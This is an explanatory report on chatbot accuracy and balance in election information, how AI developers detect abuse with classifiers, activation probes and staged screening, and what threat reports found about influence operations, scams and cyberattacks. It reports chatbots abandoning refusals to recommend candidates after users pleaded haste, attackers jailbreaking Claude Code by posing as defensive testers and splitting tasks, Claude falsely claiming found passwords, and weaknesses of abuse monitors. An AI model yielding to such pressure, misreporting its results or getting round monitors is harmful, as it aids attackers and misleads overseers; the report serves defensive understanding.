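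Even the 36% figure depends on how long the answers are. If an answer makes 20 factual claims, each with a 98% chance of being right, it has about a one-in-three chance of containing an error (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33), though most voters would never act on that error. Dewey's 5.9% figure is more useful than its 13.9% because it covers only errors that could affect someone's vote. States United was more lenient in another way, since it counted a list with missing candidates as incomplete rather than inaccurate.

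Accuracy also depends on the form of the question. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots about events that the BBC had reported the same day. The best got over 90% right when they could choose from several options, but their accuracy fell by 11–13% when they had to answer in their own words, as they would for a voter. The date of the November election is an easy question because it is the same nationwide, whereas rules on fixing a signature differ between states and change often. De la Fuente's team chose its ten states partly because their rules had changed or were in dispute, so its error rates are probably higher than a national sample would show.

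Whether a chatbot searches the web makes a large difference to its answers. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and fewer than one in ten of the uncited answers in Spanish were. This suggests that Anthropic is right to care about triggering a search. Once an answer had citations, having more of them did not mean it was better. The two most accurate models were GPT-5.5, which cited the fewest sources, nearly all of them government sites, and Gemini, which cited the most and relied much less on government sites.

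Companies mostly object that many tests use the API, while most voters use the apps, which have added safeguards. Researchers use the API because software can send thousands of questions through it. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that in 2024 Meta called the AI Democracy Projects' results "meaningless" because they came from the API rather than the apps. The researchers accepted that the apps might perform differently, but replied that many other companies build their products on the API, so voters may use these models without knowing it.

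Anthropic raised the same objection in November 2026, telling NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because Dewey did part of its research through an API, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's story. Innovating for the Public Good replied that it had checked Claude's API and web responses internally and found them comparable. In its reply, Microsoft did not dispute the figures and said it had improved how Copilot responds to election questions.

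Anthropic's objection has some merit. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, which also used the API, Sonnet 4.6 gave dates from 2024 nine times and treated 2025 as the current election cycle three times. The instructions Anthropic adds in its own app might prevent some such mistakes. But the API can't explain why Claude did so much worse than GPT-5.5, because the researchers tested both through it. Muse Spark, which they had to test by hand in Meta's own chatbot, came last. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing how often answers on Claude.ai are correct.

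Neither of the 2026 studies shows how much OpenAI's new data feed helped. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue finished testing months before the feed went live, and Dewey's October sample may include answers from both before and after the launch.

### How companies score political balance

Before each launch, Anthropic tests Claude with prompts that express opposing political views. A tester might ask for an essay in favour of strict voter ID laws, ask separately for one against them, and compare the two. Claude scores poorly if it writes a long defence of one position and a single sentence for the other. In April 2026, Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. Anthropic has published its method and prompts, so others can repeat or change the test.

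OpenAI announced its own test of political bias in autumn 2025. In its statement on the 2026 elections, the company calls itself a leader in this kind of testing but gives no score.

A score of 95% doesn't show which way the failures lean. If they split evenly between left and right, they matter little, but if they all favour one party, millions of conversations could steadily push voters towards it. The score also depends on what the testers ask. A model might write equally good essays for both sides on request and still show a slant when someone asks what happened in Congress this week. This may be why Forum AI's results look so different from Anthropic's. Forum AI's expert judges graded answers to questions about the news, and found that biased answers from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right.

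Equal treatment can also conflict with accuracy. If someone asks whether the discovery of an FBI investigation proves that the 2020 election was stolen, a good answer does not give both possibilities equal space. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue tested this with loaded questions. The models rejected the false or misleading claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, and endorsed it in 1% and 2%. Gemini and Muse Spark hedged more than the others, in 18% and 22% of English answers.

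The hedging isn't always a fault, though. One question asked how many Texas elections had been influenced, without anyone finding out, by ballot harvesters (people who illegally collect other voters' ballots). Nobody can know the number of undetected cases, so an uncertain answer may be the honest one, provided the chatbot also explains that there is no evidence of many such cases. An AI model graded this part of the study, and analysts checked only 5% of its decisions.

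Wording also affects balance. Kulp reported in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (2025) that the researchers found chatbots "sensitive to steering". A model that is even-handed with a neutral tester may therefore be less so with someone who has made their politics obvious. Dewey found that wording also affects which sources chatbots cite. When a question repeated an opponent's attack on a Democratic candidate, the share of citations that went to reference sites such as Wikipedia and Ballotpedia fell from 18% to 4%, while the share that went to partisan outlets rose, but only to 8.3%. Dewey's attack questions covered only Democrats, so the results don't show whether chatbots treat Republicans the same way.

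### Do chatbots recommend candidates?

Chatbots generally decline to pick a candidate when people ask directly. None of six AI products named one when asked "who should I vote for" in a test described in Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*. Evertune is a company that tracks what AI models tell consumers.

NPR got past these refusals easily. According to Bot Mutiny, NPR reporters asked Meta AI, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini about five New York races, posing as a liberal who cared about abortion rights, a conservative who opposed gun regulations, and an independent worried about the cost of living. All five chatbots refused at first. The reporters then said they were "in a hurry", and after two or three prompts every chatbot except Gemini gave both the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates to consider. None gave the independent a list, perhaps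 because concern about the cost of living isn't tied to one party.

OpenAI replied that the experiment was designed to produce a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that Claude produced its lists in response to the criteria in the prompts, and that it had since updated Claude's instructions for such requests. It also said that people asked whom or what to vote for in about one in 10,000 US Claude conversations sampled in late September. That share may well have risen as the election approached.

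There is a reasonable case for letting chatbots tell voters which candidates share their views. A voter who opposes gun regulations and asks which candidates agree is asking a nearly factual question, and printed voter guides have long answered it. The chatbots NPR tested helped both the liberal and the conservative, so the lists are not in themselves a sign of bias. The problem is that the chatbots refuse and then give way. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told NPR that a rule against recommending candidates "has to work every time". If a chatbot drops its refusal when the user claims to be in a hurry, the refusal protects nobody and may make the eventual answer seem more considered than it is.

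The lists also depend on the chatbot having complete information about who is running. When States United asked ChatGPT about races for governor in early 2026, 88.9% of the answers left out at least one declared candidate. Candidates were still entering some of those races, and Arizona's crowded field accounted for many of the omissions, so the figure was probably lower by November. But a voter who asks for a match and gets two names can't tell from the answer whether a third candidate would be a better fit.

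## How do developers detect abuse among millions of users?

Developers look for abuse in stages. Automated checks run on every conversation, slower and more accurate checks run on the few that look suspicious, and people read only a small part of what remains. Suppose a man wants to steal from a bank's customers. He asks a chatbot how web browsers store saved passwords, then for a program that reads them, and finally for a polite email that appears to come from the bank. A programmer might well make the first two requests, and the bank's marketing staff might make the third. The developer has to recognize the scheme from the three requests together, without blocking programmers who make only the first two.

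### Known images and new text

Abuse is easiest to detect when it involves an image that investigators have already identified. When a user uploads an image, the developer can compute its hash, a short code derived from the file, and compare it with a list of hashes of known child sexual abuse images. The developer doesn't need copies of the known images. Some types of hash still match after someone has resized or slightly altered the image. Anthropic runs this check on its own services and reports matches to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the US.

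Hash matching rarely makes a mistake, but it can't find an image that isn't on the list, such as a newly taken or generated one. Developers need a classifier to find those images, and a person has to check what it flags. The law requires companies like OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI keeps suspect images for manual review even when the customer has zero data retention.

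Text has no equivalent of the hash list, because people can word the same request in endless ways. A text classifier has to learn from examples, and a company has few real examples of some kinds of abuse, such as requests for help with a nerve agent. Anthropic starts from written rules, called a constitution, that set out what is harmful and what is acceptable in a given field. The rules might allow an explanation of how nerve agents affect the body but not instructions for making one. A language model then writes large numbers of example conversations, both harmful and acceptable, and Anthropic trains the classifier on them. If the rules change, Anthropic can generate new examples and retrain the classifier. Sharma and colleagues, who described the method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), also used large pools of harmless text to reduce false positives.

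Their system had one classifier for the user's prompt and another that read the model's reply as it appeared, so the system could cut off a harmful answer partway. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt. This helps because a reply such as "Heat it gently and keep stirring" can look harmless on its own, even when the prompt asked how to make explosives.

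### Reading the model's internal activity

Running a second language model over every conversation is expensive. If it is as capable as the model it watches, it can double the cost, according to Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. A probe is much cheaper. As a language model processes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, which reflect what the text is about. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers. The simplest kind multiplies each one by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score:

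score = σ(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

The probe reads activations that the model has to compute anyway, so it adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 calculations per token. A small separate language model would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

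A single word can wrongly raise a probe's score, as "kill" might when a programmer wants to kill a stuck process. Anthropic therefore averages the score over neighbouring tokens, so that a flag requires more than one high-scoring word.

Google DeepMind has put probes into Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, but it found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Averaging over a whole document can hide one harmful paragraph, so one design that Kramár and colleagues tested averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest result. Their study covered only what users send, not Gemini's replies.

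Agents add another difficulty because they can take many steps on one task, only some of them harmful. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that the company Reflection AI built for this purpose. It keeps a running memory, so each token's score also depends on what came before. The team trained it on conversations that an AI judge had split into chunks and labelled chunk by chunk, so the score should rise at a harmful request and fall again if the model refuses.

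The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, against 72.7% for a separate language model reading the text, at a setting that flagged no more than 5% of harmless conversations. An AI supplied the labels, so the 93.1% measures agreement with that AI. Running the probe slowed the model's output by only 0.6% in a test with 64 simultaneous users, although it needed an extra processor.

A 5% false positive rate would be unworkable in everyday use. The rate on ordinary traffic should be lower, because Reflection AI chose harmless examples that were difficult to classify. But even a very small rate causes problems when nearly all users are innocent.

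### Why screening comes in stages

A hypothetical developer has 10 million conversations, of which 1,000 are abusive. Its first filter catches 95% of the abusive ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. A second, more careful check reviews only the flagged conversations, keeping 90% of the correct flags and 2% of the false ones.

| | Abusive | Harmless | Share abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
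| Flagged by the first filter | 950 | 49,995 | 1.9% |
| Still flagged after the second check | 855 | 1,000 | 46% |

Fewer than 2% of the roughly 51,000 conversations the first filter flags are abusive, even though the filter sounds accurate. A company that closed accounts based on these flags alone would punish more than 50 innocent users for every abuser. If staff read the flagged conversations instead, at five minutes each, they would need over 4,200 hours. After the second check, nearly half of the remaining flags are correct, and reading them takes about 155 hours. But the two checks together miss 145 abusive conversations, compared with 50 for the filter alone. Running the second check on every conversation might catch some of those, but the developer would have to pay for 10 million careful checks instead of 51,000.

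The example assumes that the second check clears 98% of the false flags. In practice, both checks may wrongly flag the same conversations, since a toxicology lecture that one classifier flags as dangerous may well be flagged by another. A second check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than two separate classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more jailbreaks than either alone.

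In their finished system, a probe scores all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a language-model classifier, and the final score combines the two in nearly equal parts. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, beginning in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. The 2025 version had refused 0.38%. The flag rate includes correct detections, but most of the flags were probably false positives, because the classifiers look for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which very few people make.

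Kramár and colleagues tested a version with two thresholds. The probe cleared prompts with very low scores and flagged those with very high scores, and a language model classified the rest. Only about 8% of prompts went to the language model, and the combination made fewer errors than either part alone, although the margins of error were wide.

### From one flag to a network of accounts

Even a good classifier may miss someone writing a fake bank email, because each request could be innocent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places much of the abuse it covers in a "gray zone" of everyday tasks, such as translating text, changing code or building a website. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging each exchange separately.

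The simplest pattern is the number of flags on one account. An innocent person who has 200 conversations, each with a 0.5% chance of a false flag, has about a 63% chance of getting at least one but only about a 0.4% chance of getting five or more. Five flags are therefore much better evidence of abuse than one. These figures assume that false flags occur at random, but a nurse who often asks about overdoses, or a researcher who studies computer viruses, will set off the same filter week after week.

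Counting flags also does little to reveal harm that no classifier was built to detect. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes another method, which the company used to monitor Claude's ability to operate a computer. A model writes a structured summary of each interaction, and a further step summarises the summaries to show broader patterns. For the bank thief, the result might be "collecting browser passwords and imitating a bank", which no single request of his would reveal.

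Anthropic's Clio looks for patterns across many users by summarising conversations and grouping similar ones. This helps staff spot new kinds of abuse without opening anyone's chat. They might notice, for example, that hundreds of accounts have begun asking for glowing reviews of the same dentist. Clio is less useful against one careful criminal, whose conversations would probably not form a noticeable group.

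Once an account looks suspicious, investigators search for others run by the same people. OpenAI has described a set of accounts that each focused on a different technical task, many of them active during the same short periods. Leads also come from outside the company. In another case, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages, and security companies had already published reports on the group involved. Anthropic takes reports of jailbreaks and other problems from users and researchers. Its investigators also share intelligence with authorities and other companies, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

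Tracing an abuser is harder when the person uses the model through another company's app. A business that builds on Claude can send Anthropic an ID for each user, scrambled to hide the user's identity. Anthropic can then tell the business which user broke the rules. But businesses don't have to send the IDs.

### Bans, appeals and the police

Developers can respond to a flag without refusing the request. Claude Fable 5 can pass a suspicious biology question to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, so an innocent student gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of none. A classifier update in August 2026 cut these transfers by about 85%, according to the life-sciences AI firm IntuitionLabs. Anthropic can also switch off a tool, such as the one that operates a computer, for accounts that show signs of misuse. For a clear violation, it can warn the user, suspend the account or close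 it.

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained reviewers read the flagged exchange and the surrounding conversation, and look at how the account has been used over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for a deeper investigation. A ban can extend to the person's other accounts, and OpenAI tries to stop banned users from opening new ones. Users can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others."

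OpenAI was applying a stricter version of that test in June 2025, when its systems flagged an account for possible violence. Staff reviewed the account and banned the user but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the same person killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a town in western Canada, according to police cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

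O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision not to report the attacker's account in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. Reviewers had seen no credible and imminent planning. OpenAI also had a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company discovered the attacker's second account only after the police released the attacker's name. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for reporting and no longer requires a user to have discussed a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the account under the new rules.

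The automated detection worked in this case, and the ban closed the account. But a ban doesn't make a dangerous person less dangerous, and the company can no longer see what they write unless it finds their new account. Looser criteria for referring users to the police will probably mean more police visits to harmless people, because many people describe violent fantasies or write violent fiction and very few of them ever attack anyone. It is also much easier to see that a case deserved a referral once the outcome is known.

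### Checking who the user is

Reading a conversation more carefully can't prevent every false positive, because a security engineer testing her employer's network and a criminal attacking it may type the same words. Developers therefore ask some users to prove who they are.

In 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a passport, driving licence or other government photo ID, sometimes with a live selfie. The details come from two versions of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026). The request may appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine checks. An outside company, Persona, holds the documents, and Anthropic can view them there when necessary, for example to settle an appeal. Anthropic promises not to train its models on them.

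Verified-access programmes give approved professionals a model that refuses less. OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, had two tiers by late November 2026. In Daybreak Blue, individuals and organisations get fewer refusals from some models for work such as analysing malicious software and checking code for weaknesses. Daybreak Red is for organisations only. It covers newer general models and some specialised cyber models, although the most advanced of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval. OpenAI forbids customers from reselling their access or building it into products for other people.

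Individuals in the programme must also sign in with a physical security key, and those who already had access had until 1 October 2026 to get one. The identity check includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Verified accounts are worth stealing, and the key keeps out a thief who has only the password.

For biology, OpenAI checks the institution as well as the person. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires the research to fit the applicant's institutional mission. The institution must have someone responsible for watching for misuse by insiders, and must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects that anyone has gained unauthorised access.

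OpenAI and Anthropic at first disagreed about how many people should have access. In April 2026, Anthropic was offering Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations, while OpenAI was opening its cyber tools to a wider group of verified users, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic has since expanded access, and security teams and life scientists can now apply for its strongest model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

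The argument for wide access is that defenders need to find weaknesses before attackers do, and many defenders work alone or for small firms. But each additional account is another that a criminal might steal or an insider might misuse. Identity checks also don't show what a person intends to do with their access. OpenAI does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse, according to its *Request Daybreak Access*.

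Verification is harder for some users than for others. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI once removed some people's Blue access because of its own technical error, then asked them to reapply with no guarantee of approval. A good researcher who has no employer, or who lives where Daybreak isn't offered, may still get the standard refusals.

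### What developers cannot see

Most of these methods depend on the developer seeing the conversation, so they don't work on downloaded models and may be of little use when a cloud company rents out the model. According to Botcrawl, OpenAI has said that it can see less directly who is making a request and why when people use its models through other platforms. It may therefore restrict its more permissive cyber models there.

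Abusers can also split their work across different companies' products. OpenAI found people in one influence operation using ChatGPT to write prompts that were apparently meant for other companies' video generators. OpenAI could see the prompts but not the videos, and a company whose generator made the videos might not have seen the planning.

Companies can detect more abuse by sharing information about it. After Anthropic published details of an influence operation in 2025, OpenAI linked the operation to people whose accounts it had banned the year before. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced plans in 2026 to share information with organisations beyond its members. Sharing helps only if other companies are also looking for abuse and are willing to tell their rivals what they find.

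### The privacy objection

To detect abuse, developers use software to read everyone's conversations, and sometimes a person reads them too. Al-Sibai wrote in Futurism that many users were furious in 2025 when OpenAI disclosed that it might report people to the police. People tell chatbots things about their health, their marriages and their worst moods that they would tell nobody else. They may stop if they think a stranger may read these things, and those who stop could include someone who has violent thoughts and is looking for help.

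OpenAI replies that it limits what its reviewers can see and reports only serious threats against other people to the police. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* reports that OpenAI said in 2025 it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. OpenAI requires valid legal process or a good-faith belief that someone is in danger of death or serious injury before it gives a user's data to a government that asks for it (OpenAI, 2026). These limits apply after detection, so they don't address objections to the scanning itself.

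Business customers have had more success in changing the rules. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to connect abuse spread across many sessions and accounts. Many regulated firms found this hard to accept. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could serve its most advanced models safely without keeping business customers' data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic then announced its own alternative.

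Both systems look for patterns without the company's staff reading the conversations, but they differ in who acts on a warning. OpenAI can decide whether to intervene, whereas Anthropic's customers must find people to deal with the warnings, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. This arrangement suits a bank whose employee has lost a password, but it is less reassuring when the customer is the abuser.

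These arrangements also require some trust. When OpenAI previewed its system, outsiders could not yet check whether it found patterns without anyone at the company reading the data, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. The system does not cover consumer accounts, where the most personal conversations are likely to be.

*Improving Safety with Privacy*, by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists appeals among the challenges of designs that prevent staff from reading conversations. Without access to a conversation, staff can't judge whether a ban was fair. OpenAI lets customers who want to appeal choose to share the relevant information.

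## What have investigations of abusive accounts found?

When a developer bans a network of abusers, it sometimes publishes a threat report describing who they seem to be, how they used the model and what they achieved. OpenAI has published such reports since 2024, and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also publish them. Most of the influence operations OpenAI has exposed reached few people, although two from October 2026 got their stories into real news outlets. The cyber cases are more worrying because by late 2025 attackers were using a model to carry out most of a break-in, whereas earlier attackers had mainly used models to prepare.

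### How investigators build a case

OpenAI usually divides a case study into four parts: the people behind the accounts, their behaviour, the material they got the model to produce, and the impact. In one of the seven cases in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI followed a lead from Meta to an account that wrote about African politics, usually in praise of Russia. OpenAI found some of the text on Facebook pages that posed as African news outlets, and Facebook's settings showed that some of the pages' managers were in Russia and Ukraine. Longer articles appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. The university's library had no record of him, and his photograph matched one on a St Petersburg law student's profile.

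People also reveal who they are through what they type and when they work. One group drafted emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy but wrote its prompts in Simplified Chinese, which is standard in mainland China but not in Hong Kong, and kept mainland office hours. A user in a Cambodian fraud network gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking ChatGPT for tax advice.

Clues like these are better at showing which country an operation comes from than who ordered it. OpenAI blocks users in Russia and China, so people there use VPNs to disguise their location, and investigators have to infer it from other evidence. OpenAI therefore tends to write that accounts "likely originated" in a country, and often doesn't say who employed the people using them.

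### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a message travels from the accounts that started it. Ben Nimmo, who later became an investigator at OpenAI, proposed it in *The Breakout Scale* (2020) because outside researchers rarely know what an operation was trying to achieve and so need a measure based only on what they can observe.

| Category | How far the operation got |
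|---|---|
| 1 | It stayed on one platform, and nobody outside the operation spread it |
| 2 | It appeared on several platforms without spreading to real users, or spread to real users on only one |
| 3 | It appeared on several platforms, and real users spread it |
| 4 | Mainstream media carried it |
| 5 | A celebrity, politician or other prominent person amplified it |
| 6 | It led to a policy response or other concrete action, or it included a call for violence |

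An operation's rating depends on the furthest point it reached, not on whether it changed anyone's mind, so a campaign that almost everyone ignored can still get a high rating. In February 2026, OpenAI put one such campaign, which defended an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, at the low end of Category 4. Its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, but some regional news outlets had published its articles.

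Ratings have risen since OpenAI began using the scale. In May 2024, it reported on five operations and rated none of them above Category 2.

### From fake neighbours to a fake think tank

The accounts in the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign posed as ordinary Americans who were angry that AI data centres were pushing up their electricity bills. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the people behind them probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They used ChatGPT to write short comments and draw comic strips about a grid operator's auctions, then posted these on X next to links to genuine news stories. ChatGPT refused their requests for personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident.

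OpenAI found no meaningful spread of the data-centre campaign beyond the campaign's own activity. In the same report, it gave its lowest rating, Category 1, to a second Chinese campaign, which criticised American tariffs and technology policy. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* said the data-centre campaign had "achieved basically nothing". OpenAI has an interest in the debate over data centres because its business depends on them, but it called the debate legitimate. The fake complaints don't show whether the real ones are right.

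A Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 was more elaborate. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), users in Russia had ChatGPT write posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel, and told it to hide any sign that the writer was Russian. The institute's website had a "sovereignty index" favorable to Russia and articles under the names of apparent experts. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. One article, about migration, carried the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist.

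The operation used ChatGPT to advertise the articles, not to write them. Most posts got few views, although some related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category 3.

Reporters could check much of this for themselves. In *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) found that the site listed experts who had died before the institute existed. It also listed Susan Ariel Aaronson, an American professor, who told the reporter that she had no connection with the institute. The institute insisted that it was a legitimate think tank and that other people's use of its work did not prove that it cooperated with them. This is a reasonable objection to the claim of a Russian link, but it doesn't explain the copied articles. OpenAI could not determine how the Russian users and the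 institute were related to each other, or to a handful of real people who seem to have represented the institute in Israel.

### The first Category 5

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes one Russian and one Iranian operation. The Russian group, which OpenAI named "Dark Clark", mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. It used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to an unknown superior, which gave investigators an unusually full view of its work.

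The group ran a research organisation called the Social Research Center through an invented manager, Mia Clark. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, OpenAI thinks the group controlled the centre and wasn't merely watching it, because the group's reports discussed pay, hiring and firing. The centre employed real researchers in Latin America, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Much of what they published was original research.

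The operation's biggest success began with an email in which the Russians, according to their own reports, posed as an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one school held such an event, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The story then reached the Polish press, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. According to NPR, OpenAI considered the operation the widest-reaching it had come across because of this response. It was also the first that OpenAI had placed in Category 5.

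No step in that story required AI. Someone had to think of the trick, know that Bandera's name would anger Poles, and send a convincing email. OpenAI says that in most cases it did not see the group using its models to make campaign material. But the group did have ChatGPT write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). In one fake recording, a water company employee in Bolivia seemed to warn that the government would cut off La Paz's water, which prompted an official denial.

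AI played a larger part in the Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines". Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles on the war between the US and Iran and to write pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. It rated the articles Category 4. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention and which OpenAI rated Category 2.

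Some of those placements were easier to get than others. One of the invented journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site where anyone can sign up and post without prior review. The articles in Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, are better evidence that the writing could fool an editor. It published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors, according to NBC News figures cited by NPR.

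Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had exposed 30 covert influence operations by then, and that OpenAI says those that got material into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. This is partly true by definition, because the scale for rating reach gives at least a 4 to any operation that reaches mainstream media.

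### A romance scam with a sales department

The fraud cases also combine AI with ordinary organisation. In a case OpenAI calls "Date Bait", a network that very likely operated from Cambodia invented a dating and escort service, Klub Romantis, and advertised it on social media to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The adverts led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent each man on to Telegram. There, staff and automated messages kept up the romance until a "mentor" began pressing him to complete tasks that he had to pay for, such as buying a VIP card or putting down a hotel deposit. Each task cost more than the last. The scammers called the final demand "the kill", and blocked the victim once he had paid as much as he could.

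The scammers also used ChatGPT for office work, such as translating between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff and writing daily reports that estimated how much money each target had left to give. Their messages suggest that they were handling hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. There was firmer evidence for another scam in OpenAI's report, in which fake law firms offered to recover money for people who had already lost it to fraud. The FBI and at least one of the real law firms being impersonated had issued public warnings.

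### Cyberattacks

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They broke into a few of them. To get past Claude's refusals, they told it that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

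Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, and that people stepped in for only four to six important decisions in the campaign against each target. If that is right, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many attacks. The real gain was probably smaller because the attackers had to check Claude's results. Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work, or presented public information as secret.

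The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as internet addresses and file signatures) that other defenders can search for. Without them, outsiders could do little to confirm who the attackers were or how much Claude did.

A later Anthropic report, *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), covers a much larger group of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic matched each user's actions against ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods kept by the American nonprofit MITRE. It found that 560 accounts (67%) used Claude to help write malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving between computers inside a network the attacker has already entered. The share of accounts that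 Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

These figures cover only the accounts banned for cyber abuse on Claude for which Anthropic had enough detail to assess the attacker's techniques, as Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* explains. The study recorded 13,873 actions, or about 17 per account. Someone banned after one crude request for a virus would probably not have left enough evidence to be included, so the sample likely leans towards busier and more serious users.

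Better detection could also have contributed to the rise in risk. If attackers had not changed at all but Anthropic had become twice as good at catching the riskier ones, their share of the sample would still have risen from 33% to about 50%. Anthropic has since adjusted its classifiers and probes to look for the highest-risk users, which is sensible but will make next year's figures hard to compare with these.

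Anthropic says in the study that dangerous users now differ from the rest in "orchestration", or how well they get AI to carry out and connect the steps of an attack, rather than in technical skill. A security team that judges attackers by how many advanced techniques they know may therefore underestimate someone who knows few but has built a good system of agents.

Google's reports describe a similar change. In January 2025, Google wrote that hackers were getting more done with Gemini but were not yet developing new abilities. That November, it reported on malware that queries a language model while it runs. One such program, PromptSteal, which Google linked to a Russian state hacking group, used a model to generate the commands it needed to collect files from computers in Ukraine. The model was Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model that the program accessed through a hosting service, so banning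 Gemini accounts would not have stopped it.

Microsoft has more often gone to court. In a lawsuit made public in January 2025, it accused a group of using stolen customer credentials to access its AI service and selling that access to others, who used it to make harmful images. By June 2026, Google was also treating AI-enabled fraud as a legal problem, according to Developments Today's *Two companies disclosed different kinds of AI abuse*. Unlike a ban, a lawsuit can reach the people and servers behind an abusive account, but it is slow and of little use against a foreign intelligence service.

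### Does AI only speed up old methods?

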